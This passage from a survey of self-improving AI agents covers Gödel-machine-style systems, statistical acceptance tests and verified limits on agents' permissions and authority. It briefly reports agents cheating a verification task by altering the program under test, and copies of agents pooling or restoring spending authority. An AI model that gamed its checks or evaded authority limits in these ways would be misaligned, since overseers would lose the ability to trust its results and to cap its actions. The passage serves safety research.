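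Inaccurate measurements can let a worse evaluator replace the old one, but if every measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of the truth, one replacement can lower the true accuracy by at most $2\eta$. For example, suppose the error is at most 3 percentage points and the old evaluator's true accuracy is 80%. Its measured accuracy is then at least 77%. A replacement's measured accuracy must be at least as high as the old evaluator's, so its true accuracy is at least 74%.

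The method also helped in programming, where automatic tests exist. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, an evolving code reviewer provided a second score. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the best agent passed 82.1% of the tasks kept back for the final test, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation and 68.8% for the model in a standard scaffold. On Polyglot, the lead over fixed evaluation was smaller, 71.7% to 69.9%.

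The results for papers are harder to interpret. At a similar search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the evolved writer's papers on average, compared with 21.8% when the evaluators had stayed fixed. But the four reviewers' individual acceptance rates for the same writer's papers were 2%, 29%, 43% and 81%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. One of the four came from the search, and no human reviewer saw the papers.

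The evolved system for writing mathematical proofs had a similar problem. A panel of graders gave it 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had designed. Without the grader used in the search, the evolved system scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08.

A reviewer can agree well with human decisions about human-written papers and still accept AI-written papers too readily. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI papers that earlier reviewers, since replaced, had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. Rewarding these rejections assumes that the AI papers deserved to be rejected, and nobody had checked each one.

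### Comparing successes and failures

The systems described so far usually base an edit on one failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses comparisons between attempts already in the archive. For one kind of edit, the system compares the same agent's attempts at two tasks to find a weakness that appears in both. For another, it compares attempts at the same task by two agents from different lines of descent. The weaker agent then tries to adopt what the other did well, without copying its code.

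A simple model shows why this could help. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. If the agent fails the task and repairs a part at random, it has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the faulty one. Suppose it then fails a second task because of the same fault, and the two tasks share only three parts. Choosing among those three raises its chance to 1 in 3. Comparing the tasks would mislead the agent if the two failures had different causes.

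Liu and colleagues compared their Mendel Gödel Machine with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving both the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same budget of 200 tests and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Mendel Gödel Machine's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. The Mendel Gödel Machine reached 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between agents. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it improved from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved to 73.3%, three tasks fewer.

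The Mendel agent also did better on tasks unlike those in the search. After evolving on Polyglot, it raised the score on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley agent lowered it to 13.3%. The experiments were expensive, so Liu and colleagues could make few repeat runs, and the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

### What these systems took from the older designs

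None of these systems can rewrite everything, as Schmidhuber wanted his machine to do.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that improves other programs | Model weights and the scoring rule |
| Gödel Agent | Its code for doing tasks and for rewriting itself | Model weights and the tests |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and working methods | Model weights, the step that proposes edits, the choice of parents and the benchmark |
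| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same parts of the agent | Model weights, the search method and the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the part that proposes edits | Model weights, the choice of parents and the tests (in the main experiments) |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents, the part that edits them and their evaluators | Model weights, the search method and the data for testing evaluators |
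| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and working methods | Model weights, the search method and the benchmark |

Both systems draw explicitly on the Gödel machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as an attempt to realise the dream of building one, and Schmidhuber is one of the inventors of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The original design serves as an ideal for both, but their acceptance tests are closer to Schmidhuber's learners of the 1990s, whose success-story algorithm also measured results and gave early changes credit for later gains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that algorithm as an earlier method. Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis but not the algorithm, so their system resembles it without any acknowledged influence.

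The connection with seed AI is also a resemblance. In the main text of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite Yudkowsky only on safety. The history in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts in the 1790s and includes Eurisko, Schmidhuber's learners and the Gödel machine, but not seed AI. Schmidhuber is a co-author of the survey, which may partly explain the emphasis.

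Even so, the way these agents find rewrites is much closer to Yudkowsky's plan than to a blind search for proofs. A model reads the code, works out why an attempt failed and proposes a change to fix the problem. It can change a tool and the instructions for using it together, which random mutation would rarely do. Ren and colleagues argue that language models removed a bottleneck, because earlier self-improving systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights.

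Unlike a seed AI, these agents don't change the main source of their intelligence, the model's weights. A better scaffold only helps the model use the abilities it already has, including its ability to write the next edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code and train new models, but they left this for later work because it would take so much computing power.

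## Guarantees weaker than a proof of higher utility

A high benchmark score can be due to luck, and proving that a rewrite raises expected utility is usually infeasible. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 provide more assurance than a benchmark score but less than such a proof. The Statistical Gödel Machine requires strong statistical evidence that a rewrite is better. Other systems still require a machine-checked proof, but of a narrower property, such as that a new version cannot exceed its permissions.

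### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Suppose a program tests 100 useless rewrites, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they first posted in October 2025 and have since revised, limit this chance over the program's whole life. Their system works as follows:

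1. It proposes rewrites and may screen them cheaply on practice tasks.
2. It chooses one and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It sets an error allowance for this test, which is the highest chance it will tolerate of accepting the rewrite if the rewrite is no improvement.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks and accepts the rewrite only if the evidence is strong enough for that allowance.
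5. It counts the allowance as spent, even if the rewrite fails.

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If $\alpha_k$ is the allowance for test $k$ and all the allowances add up to at most $\delta$, then

$$P(\text{the system ever accepts a non-improving rewrite}) \le \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \dots \le \delta$$

This holds even if earlier results influence later proposals, as long as each test is valid given everything that came before it.

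One way to divide the total $\delta$ is to set $\alpha_k = 6\delta/(\pi^2 k^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$ because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$. Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and we count only the tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the rewrite is no better, it has at most an even chance of being the version that succeeds on each of these tasks.

| Test | Error allowance | Wins needed out of 100 such tasks | Such tasks needed if the rewrite wins 60% |
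|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 60 | about 100 |
| 10th | 0.0003 | 68 | about 300 |
| 100th | 0.000003 | 73 | about 500 |

The same improvement therefore needs three times as much evidence at the tenth test as at the first.

### What the tests gain and cost

Wu and colleagues compared acceptance rules on a problem small enough to calculate the true value of every rewrite. A program estimated the integrals of 36 functions, and each rewrite changed the number of intervals the program used. They ran each rule 2,000 times, with 40 rounds in each run.

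| Acceptance rule | Runs that accepted a non-improving rewrite (%) | Integrals within tolerance at the end (%) | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight tasks | 76.5 | 75.8 | 320 |
| Screening, then a test with its own 5% allowance | 0 | 77.7 | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test with a share of one 5% allowance | 0 | 77.7 | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 47.2 | 0 |

Confirming each rewrite prevented many mistakes but took about nine times as much testing as screening. Sharing one allowance among all the tests brought no further benefit. When the researchers demanded more accurate integrals, the confirmation tests were unnecessary too, because screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same final score. It used 320 comparisons per run, while the two confirmation rules used about 859 and 1,021.

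In simulations with randomly generated rewrites, sharing the allowance did lower the proportion of runs that accepted a non-improving rewrite, from 3.4–4.0% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also blocked useful changes. When even the best rewrites brought small gains, runs with a shared allowance accepted an average of 0.32 improvements, compared with 1.30 when every test had its own 5%. They ended with about a quarter as much total gain.

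Part of the reason was a limit of 512 observations per test. By the tenth test, the system had only a 4.6% chance of confirming one of the larger gains in that setting. No test with the same allowance and limit could have done better than 14.6%. For simulations of this kind, Wu and colleagues also proved that a system running forever would, with probability 1, accept only finitely many rewrites. The system could avoid this by collecting more and more evidence for later tests.

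They also tried the method on a neural network that sorts images into 100 classes. Each proposal trained the current network further at one of several learning rates. On 25,000 random draws, the first candidate was right where the current network was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system adopted it and trained the next candidates from it. The best of these scored 0.4 percentage points higher on the practice images but lost the confirmation test by 405 to 401, so the system kept the network it had. Accuracy on images not used in these decisions had risen from 65.4% to 77.4%.

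This run shows that the procedure works with real training, but two tests are too few to show how often it makes mistakes. The revised paper no longer counts several improvements from earlier experiments as certified. In one of them, the average gain was positive, but the evidence was too weak to rule out a loss.

Even when the test is valid, it certifies less than a target theorem does, because it compares the present scores of two versions and does not test whether waiting for a better rewrite would be worth more. The system is also not allowed to rewrite the scoring program, the test or the record of allowances already used.

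### Proving a narrower property

Suppose a heating controller that can rewrite its own code must never set the boiler above 80 degrees. Its programmers can route every boiler command through one line of code that replaces any higher setting with 80. A rewrite may then change everything else, and a proof only has to establish that the line is still there and that nothing bypasses it. A proof that the same rewrite raises expected utility would have to account for the weather, the people in the house and the controller's later rewrites.

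Programmers can also arrange the code to make the proof easy, and the checker can reject any program it can't verify. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can correctly judge every possible program, but a checker can still reject all unsafe programs if it may also reject some safe ones.

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that a language model writes. The model writes each agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and people supply the rule that the agent must obey. Each of the agent's calls to a language model has its own output rule. The agent samples outputs until one passes, and after too many failures it uses a fallback that the verifier has already approved. The proof therefore holds for every permitted input, whatever weights the agent's models have, so the system can keep training those models without proving anything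 again.

A program that refuses every request could obey many rules, so SEVerA also scores how useful each agent is. In one task, an agent had to add notes to a program so that a verifier could prove it correct. Earlier agents had cheated by changing the program itself, and a rule against this made it impossible. SEVerA's agents succeeded on 97.0% of these problems, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. In a simulation of airline customer service, its agents using the small model Qwen3-8B passed 52.6% of the tests and never broke the airline's policies.

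Proofs can also cover permissions. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon in which agents write new tools for themselves in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. Each tool must declare the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages. The system offers the tool to an agent only if the agent already has that access. Lean has checked a proof that a new agent starts with no permissions that the agent creating it lacks.

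The proof about new tools covers less, establishing only that an accepted tool directly names no unapproved operations. Eisenach and colleagues argue that this and the other checks together confine a malicious tool, which they have tested but not proved. They also point out that no theorem shows that a permitted action is sensible. A tool could still ruin every file its agent is allowed to edit.

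Checking each new version separately is not enough if several can run at once. If an agent with a $100 spending limit makes two copies that each inherit the limit, the copies can spend $200 together. An agent that has spent its $100 might also restore an older version that still has the money available. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) prevents both with rules that limit the total authority of all running descendants and never restore authority that an earlier version has used. The paper's proofs assume that the records are complete and that no action can avoid the check. One of its trials used an altered editing tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

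The rules themselves may need to change. In *Nidus* (2026), a change to the rules has to pass the same automatic check as any other change, while the checking program remains trusted. This prevents an agent from going around the current rules, but the check will allow a change that weakens a rule unless the current rules forbid it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) keeps a core set of safety rules unchanged through six releases and checks them on a simplified model of the system. Any new rule comes with deliberately broken models to show that the checker can fail something. The result applies to the real system only as far as the simplified model matches it.

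Lean can also check an agent's answers instead of its rewrites. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent may change how it looks for proofs of mathematical theorems, but a copy of Lean that it can't edit checks those proofs. A bad rewrite can make the agent prove fewer theorems, but it can't get a false proof accepted. This works because a mathematical theorem is an exact statement of what counts as success.

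### Can an algorithm certify a system that keeps changing?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify that a fully general self-modifying AI will stay safe. The central theorem has these premises:

- Safety depends only on what a program outputs, and a program that never outputs anything does not count as safe.
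- A computable rule turns every program into its next version. If two programs behave identically, so do their next versions.
- The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and it does not make the program that never outputs anything safe.

The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. The premises ensure that Rice's theorem applies to this property.

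Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. This conclusion does not follow. Take heating controllers again, and call one safe if it answers every sensor reading with a boiler setting of at most 80. Suppose the rewriting rule depends on how a controller answers a reading of zero:

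| Answer to a reading of zero | Next version |
|---|---|
| 60 | Always answers 61 |
| 61 | Always answers 60 |
| Anything else | Always answers 100 |
| No answer, ever | Never answers |

All the premises hold. For example, a controller that always answers 50 is safe, but its next version is not. So, as the theorem states, no algorithm can judge every possible program under this rule. But a controller that always answers 60 will alternate between 60 and 61 forever, and the first two rows of the table prove that it will always be safe. Even with an unfamiliar controller, if we know it is safe now, we can find out whether its next version will be safe by giving it a reading of zero.

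The theorem thus rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular system. A controller with two settings is far from a general intelligence, but the same kind of proof can cover an agent that is allowed to rewrite everything except a filter on its actions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted rewrites can make the theorem inapplicable, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. How much it loses depends on the property to be guaranteed. A limit on boiler settings excludes few useful rewrites, but nobody knows how to write a filter for "never harms anyone".

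*The Self-Improvement Problem* gives a more concrete reason why no general procedure exists. For any automatic acceptance test that always reaches a verdict, someone could write a program that runs the test on its own code, then works properly if the test rejects it and fails if the test accepts it. The test must therefore either accept a bad rewrite or miss a good one, as a Gödel machine's test does. A time limit on the program defeats this particular trick, because the program would run out of time before finishing the test.

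Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, finds the same difference between one case and all cases when an agent learns from a teacher. Suppose the teacher secretly picks some of the last three binary digit positions and, for any number the agent asks about, says whether an odd number of the digits in those positions are 1. The agent can learn which positions the teacher picked by asking about 1, 2 and 4, and can then provably answer for every number without help. But no algorithm can work out a sufficient set of questions for every family of rules that can be written as a program.

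### What a certificate leaves open

A program can get steadily worse even if every rewrite comes with a valid certificate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows this with a benchmark that has a time limit. The program starts out solving all ten tasks, but too slowly to score any points. Each rewrite makes one solution fast enough to count and breaks another slow one, so the score rises while the program solves fewer tasks.

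| Rewrites accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every rewrite does raise the score, so more evidence would only confirm that the system should accept it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss of slow answers, but the designers would run one only if they had thought those answers worth keeping.

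No certificate, not even a Gödel machine's proof, guarantees that the goal as written is what the designers meant. A heating controller could have any of these three and still leave a house cold:

| Certificate | What it may correctly establish | Why the house may still be cold |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The new version probably keeps the sensor closer to 73 degrees in houses like those tested | It warms the sensor |
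| Proof of a narrow property | The new version never sets the boiler above 80 degrees | It never turns the boiler on |
| Gödel machine's proof | Switching now has higher expected utility, if the axioms are true | The utility function rewards sensor readings |

A person who visits the house could notice the problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* points out that its theorems don't apply to an acceptance test that consults a person, because a person is not an algorithm that always reaches a verdict. But people can misjudge a rewrite too.
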